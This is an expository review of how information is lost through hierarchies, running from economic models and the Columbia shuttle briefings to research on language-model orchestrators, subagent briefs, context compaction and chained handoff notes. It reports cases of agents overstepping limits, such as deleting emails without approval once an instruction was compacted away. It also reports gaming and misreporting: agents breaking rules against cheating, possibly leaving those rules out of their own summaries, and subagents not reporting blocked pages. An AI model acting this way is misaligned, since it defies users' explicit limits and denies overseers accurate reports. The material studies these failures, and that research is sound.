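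A middle tier can even help, if we allow equilibria with some randomness. Formulas in the appendix cover a chief who wants ratings 30 points too high, a bias too large for any direct report to be credible, and a deputy who wants them ten points too low. The chief reports "poor" for districts below 20 and "fine" for those above. The deputy passes on every "poor" report and randomly changes three in eight "fine" reports to "poor". The director, knowing all this, rates the districts reported to her as "poor" at 40 and the others at 60. Without the deputy, she would have to rate every district at 50.

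This works because the deputy makes it less harmful for a chief to admit a problem. Some decent districts now reach the director labeled "poor", so the label is no longer ruinous. A chief whose district is at 15 would like a rating of 45, and the 40 that comes with admitting the problem is closer to that than the 60 that comes with hiding it. The gain is small, as the director's typical error falls only from 28.9 to 27.1.

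Ambrus and his co-authors argue that the deputy need not downgrade three reports in eight at random, which nobody would instruct him to do. If deputies differ slightly in how sceptical they are, and the other parties don't know exactly how sceptical this one is, the more sceptical deputies will downgrade and the rest won't, with almost the same result. Mechtenberg and Münster (2011), in *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, argue that an intermediary biased in the same direction as the expert can improve matters, as a sceptical one can.

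Laboratory evidence modestly supports mediation. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, compared direct talk with talk through a mediator. Over time, senders in direct talk tended toward sending the same message whatever the facts were, while senders using a mediator tended toward sending different messages for different facts. Players earned moderately more with mediation. In the first rounds of direct talk, senders revealed more than their interests called for, while under mediation they consistently revealed less than the theory predicts.

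In 2023 economists compared direct reporting with a hierarchy for an organisation whose subunits have private information about efficiency. If the head collects every report directly, the head may be tempted to manipulate the combined information, which makes it harder to use well. In a hierarchy, the head gives up some control and must leave more of the gains to the people with private knowledge, but can use what they know more effectively. A hierarchy is better than direct reporting only when the subunits are likely to be efficient. A middle tier can thus be worth having even if everyone in it is self-interested.

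### Ambition, trust and silence

William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) was among the first attempts to measure slant in real organisations. Read studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and a subordinate, in three large companies. Both ranked the subordinate's problems at work, and Read treated disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had not reported accurately. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two rankings agreed. This link was weaker where the subordinate trusted his superior.

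Downs's account of climbers would predict this, but the rankings don't show what anyone said or withheld. Ambitious managers may see their own jobs differently, or may spend less time on routine conversations with the boss. Agreement also doesn't show who was right, since a pair could share the same mistake.

*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) summarises Athanassiades (1973) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974) as finding that distortion varied with personal traits, such as ambition and sense of security, and with features of the organisation, such as how much authority it gave superiors. The two earlier studies' results suggested that people were especially reluctant to pass bad news upward.

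Charles O'Reilly (1978) combined laboratory experiments with surveys in *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication*. In the experiments, people played members of an organisation and chose which information to pass on. Those who had reason to distrust the receiver suppressed more, particularly information that reflected badly on themselves, and people suppressed more in messages going upward than in other messages. Surveys in which employees described their own habits agreed with the laboratory results.

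Crawford and Sobel's model has no separate variable for trust, but its results are compatible with a role for it. A subordinate who expects his superior to use bad news against him has interests further from hers than one who expects help.

### Do taller hierarchies make managers pass up less?

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predicted in 1986 that middle managers in taller hierarchies would be more willing to pass proposals up, even doubtful ones, because they know others will check them. Psychologists expected the reverse, because managers under more superiors fear criticism more and feel they have less influence over what happens. Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested the two predictions against each other.

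The field data came from a European consumer-goods firm with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008 the firm invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes, usually in about 50 words. A middle manager judged each idea. He passed it up to senior managers if he thought it might matter to the whole corporation, and he and his peers dealt with it if he thought it mattered only locally. If he considered it irrelevant, it went no further, and nobody checked his decision.

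Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas and 110 middle managers. They scored how hierarchical each business unit was by counting the subdivisions in every layer and giving the upper layers more weight. They controlled for the type of idea, the length and wording of the proposal, the size of the unit, and the age and experience of those involved. Managers in more hierarchical units sent fewer ideas up. They estimated that one more manager at a unit's second-highest level would cut that number by roughly 10 per cent. The height of the hierarchy had no such effect on ideas that managers kept for themselves and their peers, which suggests that managers in more hierarchical units were not simply harder to please.

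The study's main weakness is that its 110 managers worked in only three business units, and everyone in a unit has the same hierarchy score. Any other difference between the units could therefore produce the same pattern. Reitzig and Maciejovsky consider and reject several alternative explanations, but concede that a factor they left out may bias the result. They also had no independent judgement of how good the ideas were.

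They then ran an experiment with 60 students, who played middle managers under one or two simulated superiors. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, exactly five of them worth pursuing, and had enough money to learn the exact quality of at most six. Everyone in the simulated firm shared the gains from avoiding mistakes, both backing bad ideas and rejecting good ones. After 20 practice rounds, a third of the students continued under the same rules. Another third paid a fine of 400 units for each bad idea they sent up, to represent the fear of criticism. The rest paid 200 units for every idea they sent up, good or bad, to represent the trouble of answering questions about a proposal whose fate they didn't control.

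| Charge for sending ideas up | Change in ideas sent per round when a second superior is added |
|---|---|
| None | +0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Fine for each bad idea | −0.10 |
| Fee for every idea | −2.02 |

With a fee on every idea, the firm lost about two ideas in ten when a second superior was added. The simulated superior also pays the fee and is reluctant to send ideas further up, so the student has little reason to pay for a proposal that will stop there. Losses can therefore build up across tiers without any garbling, because silence at one tier makes silence reasonable at the tier below.

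Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that fear of criticism matters much less than lack of control. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the result depends on how well a 400-unit fine imitates the prospect of looking foolish in front of one's boss. They chose a fine partly because real fear is hard to produce in a laboratory and varies greatly from person to person.

The same trouble affects most laboratory work on slant. Assigning students to conditions at random lets a researcher identify what caused a difference, which Read could not do. But a student who earns at most 25 euros has no promotion to lose and won't be working for the same superior next year. Experiments can therefore show that people respond to a given incentive, but they can't show how strong that incentive is in a ministry.

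Surveys reach people who do have promotions to lose, but those who slant their reports may not admit it or even notice it. The samples can also be small. Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite a 2003 survey of 40 employees, who gave the hierarchy as a reason for staying silent in 20 per cent of the cases they mentioned, and point out that other causes could be mixed in. Their own field data avoid these problems because they show what managers did when nobody was asking about honesty. But the firm's records don't show why a manager rejected an idea, and failing to forward someone else's suggestion is not quite the same as hiding one's own mistake.

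### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported how the engineers' concerns had travelled up through NASA during the flight.

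The Debris Assessment Team had no pictures of the wing in orbit, so it estimated the damage with Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris cuts into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted serious penetration, but the engineers believed that it overestimated the depth, and they concluded that the heat would probably not burn through the wing. On 24 January they briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which handled engineering problems during the flight. Its manager, Don McCormack, summarised their findings that morning for the Mission Management Team, whose chair, Linda Ham, had authority over the flight.

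Some of the loss came from condensing. The title of one slide described test data as indicating "conservatism", meaning that the predictions erred on the safe side. The slide's last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, so the piece that hit the wing was 640 times larger than anything the data covered. A loyal engineer who was short of time could easily have written that title. The board drew on a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, and concluded that condensing engineering analysis onto slides inevitably loses information.

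McCormack did tell the management team that nobody was sure how large the debris was, or exactly where and at what angle it had struck. He also said that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham restated this for the meeting in one sentence as no safety-of-flight issue, a clear example of uncertainty absorption.

Other losses came from pressure. The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and three separate requests for images went up toward management. On 22 January Ham stopped the inquiry that one request had prompted. The engineers learned that they would have to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which was hard to do without the pictures. The board observed that engineers now had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it safe. Rodney Rocha, who helped to lead the team, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering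 on irresponsible". He never sent it, and later explained that he did not want to jump the chain of command.

Pressure explains a loss of information if an honest and loyal official in the same job would have avoided it. Rocha would have sent the email if he had been candid and had not feared his superiors, so by this test pressure caused that loss. But an honest and loyal official could still have left the line about 1,920 cubic inches at the bottom of its slide, so that loss may have had another cause.

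The engineers' main conclusion is harder to classify. They honestly judged that a burn-through was unlikely, but they had no photographs to go on because managers had turned down the request. The title of the slide is also hard to classify. Three days before the briefing, Ham had said in a meeting that the foam was not really a factor during the flight because no one could do much about it. An engineer who knew this may have chosen the most reassuring title without intending to please anyone.

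Although the direction of errors can help to tell slant from compression across many reports, it doesn't settle the question here. The buried figure, the missing doubts and the unsent email all made the flight look safer than it was, as slant would. But foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which had landed safely, and managers and many engineers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. People who sincerely believed that would have left the same details out of their summaries.

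## What orchestrators leave out when they brief subagents

The board that investigated the Columbia accident could read the slides and emails, but it often had to guess why people had worded them as they did. A handoff between language models leaves a fuller record, so researchers can compare the text in the orchestrator's context with the brief it wrote and with everything the subagent did next.

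### From the request to the brief

A subagent usually knows only the parts of the user's request that the orchestrator includes in its brief. Suppose a user asks for last year's sales, excluding returns. The orchestrator may write a brief that doesn't mention returns, or it may ask only for sales in Europe because it wrongly assumes the firm sells only there. Or the brief may be complete and correct, and the subagent may include the returns anyway. The user gets a wrong total in all three cases, but a better brief would prevent only the first two errors.

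A needed detail can also be missing because the orchestrator never learned it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had language models build software agents for simulated businesses. Another model played the customer, who described the job in broad terms and gave specifics only when asked. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65 per cent of the requirements, more than any other model. People drew out 83 per cent on the same tasks, although there were only two human attempts per task and participants could use an AI assistant.

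### Details that the orchestrator had

In the benchmark's standard setup, an orchestrator interviews the customer and then hands the coding to a subagent that sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10 per cent of builds, the orchestrator left out the exact names of the input and output fields. A program that labels an amount "total" when the customer's system expects "amount_due" is useless even if the arithmetic is right. Srivastava and colleagues found that the problem was worse for weaker models, which struggle with long tasks, and absent in the strongest. The 10 per cent figure covers only field names, which are unusually easy to check because they are either present or missing.

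*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well models brief subagents. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six subagents, such as a coder and a reviewer, and supplies seven to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor that no subagent needs, such as advice on formatting prompts, which might help the model write the briefs. In one version of the test, the model lists the pieces each subagent should get, and in the other it writes the briefs. It passes a scenario only if every subagent gets everything it needs and nothing else.

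The 33 models passed 17.2 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 62.0 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a strong coding model, scored only 13.9 per cent.

A model can get most individual choices right and still score this low. When Opus 4.8 wrote briefs, it included 94 per cent of the pieces the roles needed but passed only 10 per cent of the scenarios. If a scenario needs 20 correct placements and each has a 94 per cent chance, all 20 succeed only 29 per cent of the time, and any pieces that go where they don't belong would lower the pass rate further. Tullock's point about complicated orders therefore applies even when there is only one handoff.

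Models often left out background that several roles shared. In the listing version, averaged over 27 models, this background was missing from 12 to 39 per cent of lists for roles that do the work and 17 to 45 per cent of lists for reviewers, depending on how the team was organised. A reviewer without the background can still produce a confident review, so the omission may go unnoticed. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself, where the subagent would see it only after opening the file.

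Sun and colleagues never ran the subagents, so their results don't show how often a faulty brief leads to faulty work. They wrote the answer keys themselves, without checking whether outsiders would agree about what each role needs. Their scoring program searches the written briefs for distinctive phrases, so it can count a good paraphrase as an omission. That error can't explain the poor results in the version where models only list pieces, in which no model passed more than 55.5 per cent of the time.

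The usual remedies did little in the writing version. A worked example raised the pass rate of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by 80 points on ten scenarios with two roles, but by little or nothing on teams of five. Two other small models failed every scenario with or without examples. Asking three models to note privately who needed what before writing did not raise any model's pass rate. GPT-5.5 passed 63 per cent of a 30-scenario subset at medium reasoning effort, but 53 per cent at both low and high effort.

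### Details that the orchestrator adds

A brief can also contain too much. In the listing version of PerspectiveGap, the average model gave roles 2.2 pieces of information per scenario that they did not need. Most of it is true, but it can still do harm. If the coder's brief includes the reviewer's private tests, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem.

False additions are worse, because they can change the task. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models for easily checked facts: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, countries' growth rates and the launch years of products. Most questions covered several independent facts, so they were easy to split up. Each subject had one set of facts from before the models' training cutoff (the date their training data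 ends) and one set from after it.

The researchers compared four setups. In the first, a model answered from memory. In the second, it searched the web as a single agent. In the other two, it was an orchestrator that could not search but could delegate to subagents, which were copies of the same model with web search. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to brief a subagent on each item. Under optional delegation, it could answer an item itself if it was confident of the answer. Each subagent started with a fresh context and returned only a final answer. The table gives the average share of items each setup answered correctly.

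| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, better in ten and equally well in one. Optional delegation did worse in 22, better in seven and equally well in three. Many of the differences are small, and one set had only 12 questions.

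GPT-5 accounts for much of the accuracy lost to delegation. On questions about 2025 growth rates, its accuracy fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation. The other three models together scored slightly higher on those questions when forced to delegate (0.63 against 0.61). But on questions about books from 2026, all four models did worse when they delegated. A shortage of searches doesn't explain this, because a single agent asked about five books could search ten times, while an orchestrator could send ten briefs, each allowing two searches.

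The briefs about the 2026 books suggest a better explanation. One question included Abby Jimenez's novel *The Night We Met*, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so the user got the wrong year. For Kathryn Stockett's novel *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked about the most notable film of that name. The subagent's searches turned up evidence of the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on.

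The orchestrator had reason to add detail to the titles. Its instructions required each brief to be self-contained, and the example question quoted in the paper asks for the release year "for each of the following", followed by a list of titles. A subagent can't tell from a lone title whether to look for a book, a film or a song. When the model recognised the title, the extra detail usually helped. For example, naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* led a subagent to the right book. In the first brief GPT-5 wrote for each book under forced delegation, its statements about the type of work were right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent for those from 2026.

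Single agents made false assumptions too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked alone and named a type of work in its first search for a 2026 book, the type was always wrong, yet Claude got 90 per cent of the years right. A single agent has a record of making the assumption itself and can abandon it when the results contradict it, while a subagent receives the assumption as part of its instructions. When forced to delegate, Claude was 81 per cent accurate on the same books.

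All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs, though not reliably. The strongest models in AppSci-Bench, which are more recent, did not lose field names. But in PerspectiveGap, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 35.7 per cent of the time and did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

### Obstacles that the orchestrator never hears about

An orchestrator may leave information out of a brief because an earlier subagent didn't report it. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent from opening a page, but the subagent didn't mention this in its answer. The orchestrator then sent more requests that were blocked in the same way.

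Websites refused 13 per cent of single agents' attempts to open a page and 17 to 20 per cent of subagents' attempts. Single agents still answered 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation and 52 per cent under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source. The comparison is only suggestive, because the refusals may have affected different items in each setup.

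Stojanovska and colleagues then told the subagents to report every page they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 when it had to delegate and from 0.43 to 0.51 when it could choose to, still far below the 0.89 it scored alone. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got worse in both setups. A separate instruction not to repeat equivalent searches also had little effect.

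Orchestrators also sometimes failed to accept correct answers. A gpt-oss-120b subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, and the orchestrator wrongly decided that the year was 2022. Orchestrators challenged fewer than one correct answer in 300, but they delegated the task again after 6 to 9 per cent of correct answers. An orchestrator that sees only a final answer is like the receiver March and Simon described, who has little to go on except trust in the sender.

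### Instructions that disappear before the brief

An orchestrator can pass on only what is still in its context window. If compaction has removed a user's instruction, every later brief will lack it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied instructions that govern how an agent should work, such as not deleting emails without approval. They took the idea from a report by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In their experiment, a gpt-oss-120b agent reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue".

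No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The instruction survived in only 25 of the summaries. Agents deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing.

A larger test placed one of 15 instructions at the start of long histories of chat, tool use or online research. On average, the summaries retained 17 per cent of the instructions. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini's ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the setting. The researchers also took 126 instructions from problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and summarised the histories of coding agents that had solved those problems. No summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent of these instructions. Retention was much better in short histories and improved when the user labelled the instruction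 as important or gave it late in the session.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found far smaller losses. They judged that 81 per cent of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. A different judging model put the figure at about 75 per cent. The sessions came from Claude Code, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open-weight summarisers. Two of Wang's three settings also joined separate conversations, so the instruction often had little to do with the text around it. The 17 per cent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for people who use a leading coding tool.

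The average of 81 per cent is too high for some instructions, though. The summaries dropped 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that instructions about the process survived least often. The survey of 215 departments found a similar difference between output and behaviour.

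Software makers do ask for these instructions. The compaction prompt in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), requests a handoff summary for another model that includes "constraints, or user preferences". Salle and colleagues used a similar prompt when they had agents rebuild programs under three rules against cheating, and the first summary still dropped about one rule on average. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. The researchers suggest that a summariser keeps what an agent needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without the rules.

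Two other features of summaries may contribute. *You don't need long context* (2026) finds that they tend to overemphasise passages that the history repeats, so they can underweight a rule that the user gave only once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent compacts its history before the next question arrives, so the summariser has to guess what will matter.

A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes summaries that treated an open question as settled or reopened an option the agent had ruled out. An orchestrator working from such a summary could assign a subagent the wrong task, even if its brief matched the summary.

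Wang and colleagues tried storing the instructions separately. A small model read only the user's messages, listed any lasting instructions and attached the list to the summary. The list retained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, and agents complied in 93 to 96 per cent of the test questions.

### Told and still wrong

Restoring a missing instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule against deleting emails, agents still deleted some in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. Both groups worked from the same summaries, at least one of which had recast the task as deleting emails, so better summaries might have prevented some of the 13 failures.

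Prohibitions seem to weaken more easily than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. The models obeyed prohibitions 73 per cent of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation but only 33 per cent at the sixteenth, while they followed instructions to do something 100 per cent of the time. Gamage argues that obeying a positive instruction leaves an example in the conversation that reinforces it, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing. A fresh subagent's short context should help, but the advantage may fade if its task runs for many turns.

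### No disloyalty needed

The orchestrator that asked about a song had nothing to gain from the mistake. It filled a gap in its instructions with whatever was available, as did the deputy who had to decide what counted as a restaurant.

Human agencies have some protection that these subagents lacked. An inspector who doubts an order can call the district chief, but a subagent in *Lost in Delegation* could not ask the orchestrator anything before answering. An inspector may also know things that the chief doesn't, whereas the subagents were copies of the orchestrator, so neither had information about a novel from 2026. A subagent could find the novel by searching, but the orchestrator had told it to look for something else.

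One finding suggests that motives could still matter. In the program-building tests, some agents began breaking the rules against cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include it in a summary. That omission would be slant, though it would be hard to tell from compression.

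## What is lost when each summary is written from the last one

Wang and colleagues measured what one compaction removes from an agent's history. A long task can go through many compactions, each of which summarizes the previous summary plus whatever the agent has done since. If one summary omits a detail, all later ones will lack it too, unless the agent comes across it again. Psychologists studied chains like this in people long before language models existed.

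### People in a chain

In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction, in which one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, a second person does the same with that version, and so on. His best-known text was a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", which his English readers found strange. Over successive retellings, such stories became shorter and more ordinary. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings, and details that made no sense to the tellers disappeared or turned into something familiar. Williamson drew on this work when he assumed that every handoff degrades the information.

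In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had people pass on a description of a picture by word of mouth. About 70 per cent of the details were lost after five or six retellings, equivalent to losing about a fifth of the remaining details each time.

Later theory explains why the stories became more ordinary. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modelled a chain in which each listener hears a message d and settles on a belief h with the probability P(h | d) that Bayes' rule gives it. The listener then passes on a message, choosing each possible message with probability P(d | h). Suppose the beliefs at one point in the chain follow the prior P(h), which is what people would believe before hearing anything. The beliefs one step later are then

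Σ_d Σ_h P(h) P(d | h) P(h′ | d) = Σ_d P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

so the prior reproduces itself. Under mild conditions, a chain that starts with any other belief drifts toward the prior.

Suppose one fire exit in ten is blocked, everybody knows this, and each speaker says the wrong thing by mistake one time in five. An inspector who has seen a blocked exit tells a colleague, who weighs the message against the one-in-ten rate and has a 25 per cent chance of believing it. The chance that the next listener believes the exit is blocked is 13 per cent, and for the one after that it is 10 per cent, the same as if nobody had inspected it. Everyone is honest and reasons correctly, but the unusual news is still replaced by what they already expected.

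This result assumes that nobody in the chain learns anything new, so it doesn't rule out chains that accumulate knowledge. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), 80 people in ten chains of eight played ten simple video games whose rules they had to work out for themselves. Each player had two lives per game, read a message from the previous player before starting, and left a message for the next one. The inherited message was already in the text box, and players could edit, extend or delete it. Part of their pay depended on how well the next player did.

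The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. The median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives in an earlier study. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual after roughly the same number of lives, so replacing the player every two lives seemed to slow progress very little.

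Players could edit the message they inherited, which probably explains part of this success. Those who did badly changed little, so a good message could survive a poor player largely intact. In some chains, a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, and the next player mastered the game. The messages also had no tight length limit, so players didn't have to drop old observations to make room for new ones. Tessler and colleagues caution that messages written from scratch might not work as well.

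### Eight lives and a 300-character note

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) adapted this design to language models and reached a different result. The agents had to discover how 56 small text-based programs, called worlds, worked.

In one of the worlds, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials have the right settings and the agent has made one other move first. Two of the lamps show the right settings in a code of off, dim, bright and blinking. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. None of these rules appears on the screen, and the agent doesn't know what its goal is. A row of five marks shows its progress.

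A life is one attempt at a world, and its score is the highest mark the agent reaches, from 0 to 5. Each life has a different layout and different starting values, so the agent can reuse the rules but not a sequence of moves. Liu listed each world's rules as five to eight facts and fitted them all into a note of at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the model Liu used to check the worlds, reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with this note and 0.6 per cent without it.

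When a report leaves something out, the writer either never knew it or knew it and didn't include it. These two failures are hard to tell apart in ordinary work, but knowing the rules in advance makes it possible to separate them. Liu could check every note against the list of facts.

The main comparison was between a single agent that played eight lives in one conversation, remembering everything, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each. An agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor. After its life, it wrote a new note based on that one and what it had just seen. The situations and their order were the same in both setups.

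The table gives the average scores of six models. The scores for the chain and the single agent cover lives five to eight, after there had been time to learn. The share of learning lost is the gap between the single agent's score and the chain's, divided by the single agent's gain over an agent that knew nothing. The last column shows how many lives the single agent needed to match the chain's score in its eighth life.

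| Model | Told nothing | Chain | Single agent | Told the rules | Share of learning lost | Single agent's lives to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
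| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

Every model did worse in the chain, by a margin too large to put down to chance, though DeepSeek's figures cover only 31 worlds. For most models, a chain did about as well after eight generations as a single agent did after four lives. The chains kept improving up to the eighth life, so they learned slowly rather than getting stuck. The share of learning lost doesn't follow ability closely, since GPT-5.6 Luna learned more than GPT-6 Luna but lost a larger share.

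### Where the loss comes from

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over after every life, each handoff shortens the history to 300 characters, and the writer of each note has only the previous note and one life to work from. Liu ran two more chains to separate the effects of these differences.

In one chain, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, including every screen and action but not the earlier agents' reasoning. This changes the agent without compressing the record. In the other chain, each new agent still received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record, so each note was compressed directly from that record rather than from an earlier summary.

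Let M be the score of the single agent, F the score of the chain that passes on the full record, C the score of the chain whose notes come from the full record, and R the score of the ordinary chain. Then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first term is the loss from changing the agent, the second is the loss from one compression, and the third is the loss from repeated compression. Liu measured all three for three models, on the ten worlds where each model had lost the most.

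| Model | Changing the agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Replacing the agent caused no measurable loss in performance when the new agent had the full record. With GPT-6 Astra, fresh agents did slightly better than a single agent that worked throughout, possibly because the single agent's conversation also contained all its wrong guesses.

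Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the total loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one compression caused about as much loss as repeated compression, so a weaker model may also be worse at summarising a full record.

Repeated compression accounts for 82 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's total loss, but this figure needs care because the other two terms are 55 per cent for one compression and minus 37 per cent for changing the agent. Comparing the ordinary chain with the chain that had the full record avoids the problem of a negative term. By that comparison, repeated compression causes 60 per cent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 69 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 47 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

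The choice of worlds may also exaggerate the effect. Liu picked the worlds where the ordinary chain had done worst compared with the single agent. Some of those chains were probably just unlucky, and new chains would have done better on those worlds even with the same kind of notes. Liu ran GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 worlds, which avoids this problem. Notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 marks (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 lost. That is 61 per cent, a safer estimate than 70 per cent.

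Liu argues that the 300-character limit was not the main obstacle, since the rules always fit and writers who had the full record did much better under the same limit. But longer notes also helped. On its ten hardest-hit worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary chain with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, which is higher than the 3.47 it got with 300-character notes written from the full record. A longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions, so it can partly replace the full record.

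Different instructions helped much less. Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note instead of starting again, as Tessler's players had done, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. With 1,500 characters, asking writers to mark what they had verified and record what they couldn't explain gave 3.49, compared with 3.83 for the plain request.

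### Why the loss falls on tasks a model can only just learn

The loss was larger in worlds that were harder for GPT-6.1 Sol to solve alone. On average, it lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that took three or four, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

An agent that works out the rules in one life can write them down. When this takes several lives, each agent has only part of the evidence and may not know which part matters. In an invented example based on the world with the dials, the operation succeeds in the first life with the left dial at 3 while a lamp is blinking. The agent doesn't know that the lamp matters, so it writes only that the left dial should be set to 3. In the second life, the lamp is dim and 3 fails, so the second agent writes that 3 sometimes works. By the fourth life, no agent can learn which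 setting went with which lamp, because the notes never mentioned the lamps. An agent with the records of all four lives could compare them and work out the code.

The writer can't prevent the omission by being more careful, because the detail, like the make of the lock in the fire inspectors' reports, becomes important only when someone sees it next to other details.

A model also loses nothing on a task that is too hard for it, because it learns nothing to pass on. The four weaker models learned little in the worlds with machines like the one above, even as single agents, and lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks there. Their largest losses were in worlds about tools, care and trade, several of which were easy for the stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol, however, lost 2.23 marks in the machine worlds. A better model therefore passes on simple lessons without loss, but it also starts to learn harder ones and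 loses part of those.

The notes' contents fit this account. Liu had another model answer multiple-choice questions about each world using only the note, to find out which facts it contained. In the ordinary chain, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated 30 per cent of the facts correctly after the first life and 50 per cent by the fifth, with no improvement after that. A fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time.

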